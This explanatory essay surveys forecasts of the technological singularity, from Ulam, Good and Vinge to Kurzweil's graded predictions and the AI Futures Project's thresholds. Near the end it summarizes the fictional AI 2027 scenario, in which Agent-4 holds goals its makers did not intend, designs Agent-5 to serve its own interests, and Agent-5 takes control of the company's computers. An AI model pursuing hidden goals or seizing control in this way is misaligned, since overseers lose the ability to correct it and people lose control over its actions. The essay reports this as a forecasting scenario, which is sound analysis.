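# What is expected before the technological singularity, and why the decade leading up to it is hard to picture

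## What the singularity is and what counts as a milestone before it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Most writers now expect that intelligence to be artificial intelligence (AI). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it had already begun, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Several prominent researchers replied that it had not.

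People who expect a singularity argue mostly about when it will happen and whether humanity would come through it well. They also disagree about the ten years before it, whenever those turn out to be. Some expect upheaval in work and science well in advance, while others think those years could look fairly ordinary until close to the end. Forecasters disagree partly because the word "singularity" has had different meanings since the 1950s, so they are not all counting back from the same event.

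### From von Neumann to Vinge

The use of "singularity" for this idea goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had died in 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam puts the preceding remark in quotation marks but not this one, so nobody can tell how much of the wording was von Neumann's. Later writers often miss this; in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, for example, the futurist David Wood prints the sentence as von Neumann's own speech.

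Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's published worries at the time were about technology in general. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology?*, he described a "rapidly maturing crisis" and blamed it on a world that had become too small and too poorly organised for its technology. The idea of machines overtaking people was circulating separately. Alan Turing argued in 1951, in a passage that Wood quotes, that once machines could think "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

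The statistician I. J. Good turned that hunch into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was mainly looking for a theory of how such a machine might represent meaning, and expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a famous passage, which Vinge reproduces, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to design one better than itself, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile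 enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the definition guarantees that the machine designs better machines than people can but sets no minimum size for each further improvement. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who expects an explosion, compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. It runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 of another, then 0.81, and the total never passes 10. If the average is 1.1, the total is about 16 after ten rounds and about 1,160 after fifty, and it keeps growing. Two people can therefore accept Good's account of what the machine could do and still expect very different futures because they disagree slightly about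 this average, which Good had no way to measure.

Vinge brought the word and the argument together. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Omni* magazine in 1983, he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His 1993 essay names four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge's reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans. Without that, he thought, people would get only a glut of technology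 that they never properly absorbed.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explains that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there need become infinite. He did not use the word to mean a curve shooting up to infinity. For example, the graph of the absolute value of x has a singularity at zero, where the line is unbroken and its height is finite, but it turns a sharp corner and has no single slope. From physics he took the idea that the rules change at such a place, and that what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before.

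### Three claims under one name

Vinge's version of the singularity contains three claims: greater-than-human minds will exist, progress will then accelerate out of control because those minds will build better ones, and people will be unable to predict the future. Writers use "singularity" for any of these claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

The 0.9 case above is an example of superhuman intelligence without a runaway. Ulam's sentence describes change too fast to follow, without any superhuman mind. Wood quotes a similar definition from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Unpredictability comes in degrees. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that you must play at its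 level to know where it will move. That is right about the moves, but a weak player can still predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. Wood gives the example of a nuclear bomb that a terrorist has wired to a radioactive trigger. The result will predictably be devastating, even though nobody can tell when the bomb will go off.

Yudkowsky complained that people mash these ideas into "Singularity paste". He argued that their modest forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. For example, someone who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law (the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip) assumes that smarter-than-human minds will not speed up progress and that people today can foresee what such minds will do.

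Even the seemingly simplest claim, that superhuman minds exist, is hard to date. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the objection that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which every mind could be ranked. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney make the same objection in remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, noting that AI far exceeds people at some tasks while failing at others that any child can do. If so, machines pass people at one task after another, over years. The usual solution is to define the levels by breadth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work that people do, and superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at practically every mental task. These definitions help, but they make the date depend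 on tasks that AI masters late, and the public mostly hears about the early ones.

Statements made in 2026 show why the definition matters. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman said on a podcast, and ABC News took this to mean that AI had reached the threshold for runaway self-improvement. Elon Musk had announced the singularity a few days earlier. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he cited AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. These are evidence of how capable the machines are, but little evidence of runaway self-improvement. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken only of "the foothills of the singularity". In the journalist Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity,"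 and Stuart Russell of Berkeley pointed to Altman's own recent estimate that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

If the singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, Russell and Yampolskiy have the stronger argument, because AI that speeds up research under human direction is not yet driving progress. But a shared definition will not end the disagreement. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) interviewed two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on whether AI had met it.

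### Why the years before are a separate question

Vinge argues that the future becomes unpredictable once minds beyond ours make the decisions, because we cannot work out what they will choose. Until then, the leading actors are still people, working in companies and governments whose habits others can study, and trends, budgets and past experience are still of some help in predicting what they will do.

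Vinge (2010) drew this distinction himself in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at an AI conference. He thought we knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". On whether we knew more about the run-up, he wrote, "This should be a more tractable question; maybe 'yes'." He still stood by his window of 2005 to 2030.

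Milestones before the singularity may be hard to identify because it might come with little warning. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a "hard takeoff", a transition lasting perhaps less than 100 hours "without obvious precursors", and compared any warning to what precedes an avalanche or an earthquake. In that case, someone could carefully observe the whole decade before it and learn very little.

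People may also fail to notice the end of the decade when it comes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that Musk and Altman both used the image of a black hole in 2025. In February, Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon," the boundary from behind which nothing can return. In June, Altman placed humanity past it. Bostrom pointed out, in comments that also appear in The Week, that someone falling in notices no change at the moment of crossing. People who missed the crossing could identify the final decade only much later, if at all.

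Wood argues that the timing of the singularity is as unpredictable as its consequences, because software breakthroughs do not follow smooth curves and nobody knows whether AGI needs one new idea or a dozen. People living in the decade before the singularity would therefore have no reliable way of knowing that they were. The run-up is easier to study than the aftermath, but mainly for someone who already knows when the singularity happens.

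### Terms for describing the run-up

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive, usually given as a spread of probabilities over years. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2080. The median is 2040, but this person thinks AGI is just as likely to arrive later, possibly forty years later. Newspapers may leave out this spread and report that the person "expects AGI in 2040".

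Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Vinge spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. The length of takeoff largely determines what the decade before the singularity contains. If the singularity comes with superintelligence, an eight-year takeoff means that human-level AI arrives two years into the decade and people live alongside it for the other eight. With a 100-hour takeoff, human-level AI arrives only in the last five days of the decade.

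Recursive self-improvement, the engineering version of Good's argument, means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or the production of chips. AI will probably take over the software loop first, where the main delay is the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production will probably come last, because it requires building factories. Shivam treats recursive self-improvement as a checkable condition that is either present or absent. Altman's 2025 description of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" implies that it comes in degrees, which seems more accurate while people and machines share the work. Forecasters have since proposed exact thresholds for how much of AI research machines must do.

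Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its invention into ordinary use. It can take years or decades, and until it happens a new capability may change very little outside the laboratory that produced it.

That gap is the reason to distinguish two kinds of milestone. A milestone is a development whose arrival people can recognise and date. A technological milestone is a new capability. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades, and mathematicians checked it in July 2026. A cultural milestone is a change in how people live, work or think. By Anthropic's own account, its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into its products that summer, work its engineers used to do by hand. Shivam reports both examples. The counterexample can be dated because it either works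 or it doesn't. The engineers' work changed gradually, so someone must choose a threshold before dating the change, such as the month when the models' share of the code passed half. Cultural milestones nearly always need such a choice, and forecasters who choose different thresholds can disagree about whether a prediction came true.

### The pictures to compare

Vinge and Kurzweil gave the earliest descriptions of the decade before the singularity. Vinge described warning signs, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs, and Kurzweil predicted dates for particular advances. Many current forecasters expect AI to take over AI research first, inside a few companies, and nearly everything else to follow soon after. Others expect science, the economy and daily life to change greatly while AI is still well short of superintelligence. A more sceptical group thinks AI will spread slowly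 and that nobody will be able to identify a final decade. These groups disagree about whether AI speeds up its own development, the order in which the milestones arrive, and how much culture and the economy change before the endpoint. Some of the disagreement also comes from choosing different endpoints.

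## Vinge's warning signs and Kurzweil's dated predictions

Vinge listed changes that people should notice as the singularity came closer, which helps readers judge which way the world is moving. He dated none of them, and for the singularity itself he gave only the window of 2005 to 2030. Kurzweil instead attached years to hundreds of predictions, from keyboards on portable computers to machines that claim to have feelings, so readers can check each one when its year arrives.

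### Vinge's symptoms

According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were the first to find the future hard to picture. They try to work out in detail what technology will do, and by 1993 more and more of them had run into "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once been comfortable setting a galactic empire millions of years ahead. Now careful extrapolation suggested that the future would soon become unknowable, so even a story about settling the solar system might be set beyond the wall. Vinge expected people in other creative work to run into the same difficulty, but his one example was about impressing readers rather than predicting the future. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to make anything look spectacular once everyday technology could produce every visible effect.

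Vinge also expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs. He pointed to software that did algebra and to computer-aided design, which already spared people most low-level drudgery. He thought truly productive work would fall to an ever smaller and more elite part of humanity, until the true technological unemployment that had long been predicted arrived. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon seem ordinary. He expected the idea of the singularity itself to become more prominent until everyone took it for granted, and company heads now announce the singularity on podcasts.

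Vinge did not quantify any of these symptoms. He already counted algebra software as a sign in 1993, when by his own estimate the singularity was anywhere from twelve to thirty-seven years away.

Vinge thought sceptics would get good press for a while yet, because nobody could sensibly expect a human-equivalent mind before computers matched the brain's processing power. Even then, the software would probably take many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. If so, the last years before the singularity might include a period when computers are powerful enough but projects keep failing and the sceptics look right.

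Nobody knew how far off that hardware was. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, or 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if they were right, there might never be a singularity.

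Vinge still expected the event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. A surprise could still follow decades of symptoms, because the symptoms come from technology spreading through society, whereas a single experiment could start the runaway.

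### Four routes at once

By 2010 Vinge had revised his four routes to superhuman intelligence. He kept AI, networks and the close joining of people to computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He replaced biological improvement with Digital Gaia, his name for networked sensors, processors and moving parts built into nearly every object and into people. He expected all four to develop at the same time and affect one another.

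The decade before the singularity would look different depending on the route. If AI leads, the signs would come from research laboratories, and Vinge picked out self-driving cars and machine translation as the work to follow after 2010. In his 1993 essay, he thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably much easier than building AI, because humans already have solutions to the hardest problems of building a mind. He supposed that even then, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. On this route, people would get better tools every year, and an observer would struggle to say in which year the person and computer together became superhuman.

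Networks raise a similar difficulty, because the intelligence belongs to no one member. Vinge noted that a network can include only a few billion people, while its machines have much more room to grow, so the balance could shift toward the machines without any new invention to signal it. With Digital Gaia, the change would happen in ordinary objects. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers across the four routes, many of whom did not know they were contributing to a singularity.

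Vinge considered this breadth one of the strongest arguments that a singularity is likely, since if one route failed, others would remain open. But having more routes also makes the decade harder to predict. Four routes that may succeed alone or in combination, in any order, allow 64 different sequences. The variety of routes also led Vinge to change his historical comparison. He had long compared the singularity with the rise of humans among the animals, in which one new kind of mind appeared. He came to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer comparison. The new era might likewise produce many kinds of mind within decades, unless the first ones blocked the rest.

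Most writers have since settled on AI as the leading route. If they are right, the decade is easier to picture than Vinge thought.

### *Rainbows End* and the signs of failure

Vinge tried to show such a world in his novel *Rainbows End* (2006), which takes place in 2025. Robert Gu, a famous poet, recovers from Alzheimer's disease thanks to new treatments and has to go back to school. The people around him wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses that lay digital images over what they see. Medicine and education have changed enormously, but people still seem to be in charge. Vinge never quite settles whether an online character called Rabbit is more than human.

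Vinge also left the question open outside the novel. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2007) offered the book as a possible illustration of a future without a singularity, a peaceful golden age in which well-informed people with good communications behave more wisely than their elites. He added that this depended on how one read the evidence of "incipiently transhuman players". Vinge could therefore imagine a world in detail, include many of his own symptoms of an approaching singularity, and leave open whether one was on the way, though a novel is not evidence of what 2025 would be like.

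The same talk lists a causal chain of signs that the singularity is not coming. Vinge called this outcome the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was. Nobody works out how to "do the software", so programming remains the work of software engineers. Large projects that try to exploit faster hardware fail, some so badly that their owners can only abandon them. Attempts at total automation go wrong on a scale that human error rarely reaches. Human flight controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once. Customers then lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails although nobody has hit an obvious physical limit. Data storage keeps improving longest, because its structure is simple and regular. People end up with superb entertainment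 and vast databases that they lack the software to exploit.

In 1993 Vinge had given a shorter version, in which hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Both versions blame stalled hardware on a failure to automate difficult mental work, which makes them easier to check than the symptoms. That first step no longer seems to hold, since Anthropic says its models write most of the code in its products.

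Even so, a singularity may not follow. AI could write good software and progress could still level off, because each improvement leads, on average, to fewer than one more. Vinge's chain leaves out this case, since it starts from software that never works. He never thought failure was the likely outcome, and in 2007 he still considered the singularity the most likely future, short of a catastrophe.

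### How Kurzweil gets a date

Kurzweil (2010) explains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, because most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. He collected data and concluded that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Progress compounds because engineers use the latest technology to build the next.

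Each technology eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s. Kurzweil argues that researchers look for a replacement as a limit approaches, and that transistors and then integrated circuits continued the overall curve. By his count, integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes, are only the fifth technology on that curve, which he traces back to the machines that processed the 1890 United States census. He does not claim to know which company will win a market, or when peace will come to the Middle East.

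Kurzweil turns the curve into a date by estimating how much computing a task needs and finding the year in which people can afford it. For the human brain, he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second per connection. That gives 20 million billion calculations a second, or 20 petaflops, which he expected a top supercomputer to reach by 2009. In a 2008 Scientific American article, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020 and the software for intelligence to follow by 2029.

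The nine years for software are the weakest part of Kurzweil's calculation, because he did not derive them from a price curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) proposed getting the software by reverse-engineering the brain with ever better scans. The language models that have since made 2029 look less far-fetched learned from text instead. If human-level AI arrives by then, he will have been right about the date and the importance of cheap computing, but wrong about the method.

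### The predictions, from 2009 to 2045

Most of the graded predictions come from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes the world at ten-year intervals. He predicted that by 2009 most portable computers would have no keyboard, and people would commonly wear computers in clothing and jewellery. Displays would project images onto the eye, and telephones would translate between languages. Doctors would almost always diagnose patients using an expert system, and unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he also predicted that software would handle instruction in schools, while teachers would mainly look after pupils' motivation and well-being.

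For 2019, he predicted that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of computer circuitry, and that neural networks and genetic algorithms would take up most of the world's computing. He also predicted that people would begin to have relationships with automated personalities as teachers, companions and lovers. *'Human' machines*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book when it came out, cites his prediction that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity. That prediction will almost certainly fail, since only about three years of the decade are left.

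Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would have read all the world's literature and would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He also predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would believe them. That last prediction is about human opinion, so a survey could test it without settling whether the machines are conscious.

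Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045. His 2005 book derives the date from the same hardware curve, as the year in which people will create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He chose the billion threshold; a million would have put the date about ten doublings earlier. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2045 date and defines the singularity as the merging of people with AI. Kurzweil expects tiny machines to connect human brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, expanding the brains' computing power millions of times. He accepts that people today cannot comprehend such a change, but thinks those living through it will grow smarter quickly enough to adapt.

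Vinge and Kurzweil are therefore describing different decades. If Vinge's singularity came at the end of his window, the decade before it would run from 2020 to 2030. Kurzweil's runs from 2035 to 2045 and starts about six years after he expects AI to reach human level. Both extended the same hardware trend, so they nearly agree about when AI will reach that level, but they disagree about what happens next. Vinge thought the human era might end within a month or two of the breakthrough, or even a day or two. Kurzweil allows sixteen years, during which people change alongside the machines. By Vinge's definition, Kurzweil's forecast might put the singularity in the 2030s, when Kurzweil expects AI to become superintelligent.

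### How the predictions did

Kurzweil has graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In early 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of them looked wrong, and Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. According to IEEE Spectrum, he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", or 94 per cent in total. That October Kurzweil published a longer review that found 147 predictions in the same book and counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to 86 per cent. He was still quoting that figure when Fortune (2017) interviewed him, though he said he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009.

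"Essentially correct" means that the prediction was likely to come true within a year or two. Kurzweil defends the category by pointing to a $20,000 bet he made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil says his own vision would still be correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair reply to someone who says machines will never pass, but it is little use to anybody relying on the timetable, which Kurzweil says sets him apart from other futurists.

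Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 1999 book's account of 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers took part, one of whom graded every prediction. Of their judgements, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong also gave the nine volunteers equal weight, in case those who had graded most were skewing the result, but this made little difference. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, was harsher, at 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

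The predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of them on the same scale. They rated the predictions true or weakly true in about a quarter of their judgements and plainly false in half. The volunteers agreed unanimously on just five predictions, all of which they marked false.

The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes had also found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong, including his forecast of continued economic expansion in what turned out to be a year of deep recession. In 2022, Luu, a software engineer, reviewed the records of several well-known futurists and, using Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

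| Grader | Predictions graded | Share right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010, in IEEE Spectrum | 108 for 2009 | 94% | Correct, or expected within a few years |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | Correct, or expected within a year or two |
| Armstrong, nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% of judgements | True or weakly true |
| Armstrong, second group | The same set | 30% of judgements | True or weakly true |
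| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Luu's own grading |

### Why the grades differ

Part of the gap comes from how predictions are counted. Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which makes Kurzweil half right if the parts count as two predictions but wrong if they count as one. Splitting can also hurt him. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who splits them records four failures instead of one.

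Exponential growth makes it harder to agree on the size of an error. In late 2010, the world's fastest supercomputer had about an eighth of the 20 petaflops that Kurzweil had predicted for 2009. A critic called the prediction "laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that he was off by only a few years, because IBM would have a 20-petaflop machine running in 2012. Both were describing the same error, because if supercomputer speeds double every year, an eightfold shortfall is a three-year delay.

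Most of the disagreement, though, is about how widespread something has to be for a prediction to count as true. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To reach a dozen, he counted the phone, camera and music player in someone's pockets, the notebook and printer on the desk, and the several processors inside some of these devices. He also marked as true his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, because makers of image sensors and some other components used them. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would have only about 6 per cent of the non-memory chip market even by 2015. Readers who replied to Armstrong added that either side could be wrong about the facts, since volunteers may not have heard of a new product and Kurzweil may think it more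 widespread than it is.

The volunteers' grades are the better guide to when people's lives will change. Kurzweil's 86 per cent mostly shows that he is good at naming technologies that will exist in some form near the predicted date. A display that the army uses and a few shops sell satisfies his reading of the prediction, but it has not changed daily life.

The grades don't measure how hard the predictions were. Armstrong argued that even 30 per cent is far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. Several readers asked what score chance would produce, which is hard to answer without a set of rival predictions from 1999. Some of Kurzweil's successes were also less original than they seem. His 1990 book foresaw a society that used computer networks for everyday business, but IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel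 terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers.

Luu objects to the method as well as the results, arguing that Kurzweil rounds his data up until they fit an accelerating curve. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth had been roughly linear or slowing since 1950. Luu also argues that Kurzweil predicted ever faster growth in computing when chip engineers already expected a slowdown.

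Kurzweil's predictions about computing have held up better than those about life expectancy. By his own figures in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. That is steady exponential growth, without the extra acceleration that Luu criticises. It supports many of Kurzweil's predictions about hardware, but gives much less support to those about medicine, schools or what people believe.

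Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated elaborate rules for their Turing test bet in advance, but no such rules exist for the prediction that people will believe machines that claim to be conscious. Kurzweil did not say how many people would have to believe them, or which machines, so graders in 2029 could disagree about the prediction much as earlier graders disagreed about what was "common" in 2009.

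## The view that automated AI research comes first and the rest follows quickly

Kurzweil's predictions for specific years covered clothing, schools, medicine and war, because he expected cheap computing to change all of them before the singularity. Many current forecasters think AI will first take over the work of building better AI, inside a few companies, and that most other changes will follow soon after. If they are right, progress in those companies' research departments will be a much better sign of how close the singularity is than changes in hospitals, schools or shops.

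### Why AI research might go first

AI researchers mostly write code, run experiments on computers and interpret the results. AI can do this work without a robot body, a factory or a professional licence, and a company that builds a new model can use it for research the same day. A hospital would have to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before using the same model for diagnosis. Code is also good training material because a computer can quickly check whether it works.

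Companies also have a strong motive to automate AI research. One that automates part of its research moves faster than its competitors and can use the lead to automate more. AI that does an AI researcher's work could also help produce AI lawyers, doctors and engineers, so it could affect many more fields than AI that only does legal work. This is Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine with a weaker requirement, since the machine only has to be good at AI research.

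Some people in the industry think automated AI research is near. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a model to train its own successor from start to finish "within a year or two". Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that this might happen first with a smaller model, because the most advanced ones cost far more and take many people's hard work. He also reprints a joint statement in which AI company leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, say the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Companies that need investors have a reason to say this, but the leaders also warn that progress could outrun people's ability to control it and ask for the option to buy time, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

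### The four thresholds

The most detailed version of the sequence is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It begins with the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI doesn't have to be better than the engineers at everything. Kokotajlo's best guess is that a company would reach this point when AI made its coding about 20 times as fast.

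People still have to decide what to try when they have an automated coder. The group calls the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them "research taste". A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at this too. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the group's model, human AI researchers become obsolete once it arrives.

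Those two thresholds concern a single occupation. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Superintelligence must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 at some task and the best person 130, a superintelligence would need 190. Few tasks have a scale for measuring such gaps, so people might argue for some time about whether AI had crossed the last threshold.

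The weakest step in the argument is from the second threshold to the third, because being excellent at AI research does not automatically make a system an excellent surgeon or diplomat. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. It also allows for a slower transition than the name "intelligence explosion" suggests. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder and a 60 per cent chance that it would arrive within three years, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of more than three years without it.

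### *AI 2027*, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the sequence into a story with dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and measures the company's pace with a multiplier. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

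The story starts slowly. In mid-2025 AI agents order burritos and add up expenses, but often do it badly. Late that year OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times the computation used to train GPT-4, and develops Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge its companies' AI research. By the end of that year junior programmers are struggling to find work, the American stock market has risen 30 per cent, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington.

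In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of research. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. OpenBrain keeps it secret, but Chinese spies steal it in February. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain produce Agent-3 in March. Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", which in this story means an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By June the AIs make a week's worth of progress overnight. Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful, although research would still slow by half without the few who can.

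In September, in the *AI 2027* scenario, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 also has goals that its makers did not intend. A whistleblower tells the New York Times about this in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

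| Date | Inside OpenBrain | Multiplier | What the public can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists researchers | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 and a cheaper version |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, the superhuman coder | 4 | No change |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 | No change |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | Agent-3-mini, released in July |
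| September 2027 | Agent-4 at work | 50 | No change |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, in the race ending | Not stated | Software that Agent-5 designed |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 controls the company's computers | Not stated | Agent-5 |

The team predicted when the later steps would happen by estimating how long each would take people without AI, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. If AI made research 25 times faster, for example, eight years of human research on algorithms would take about four months.

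The team did not claim that events would follow this calendar. When they published the story, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. They thought the changes they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, the last year of the story would take five years, giving everyone outside the company much more time to notice. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that detail makes a forecast less likely to be true, but that he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is improbable. The team has since revised its dates, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story.

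### The condition for a runaway

The later steps come quickly only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, on the same chips. But each advance uses up some of the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the gains from better software could outweigh the growing difficulty, so that AI progress would accelerate even if nobody built another chip.

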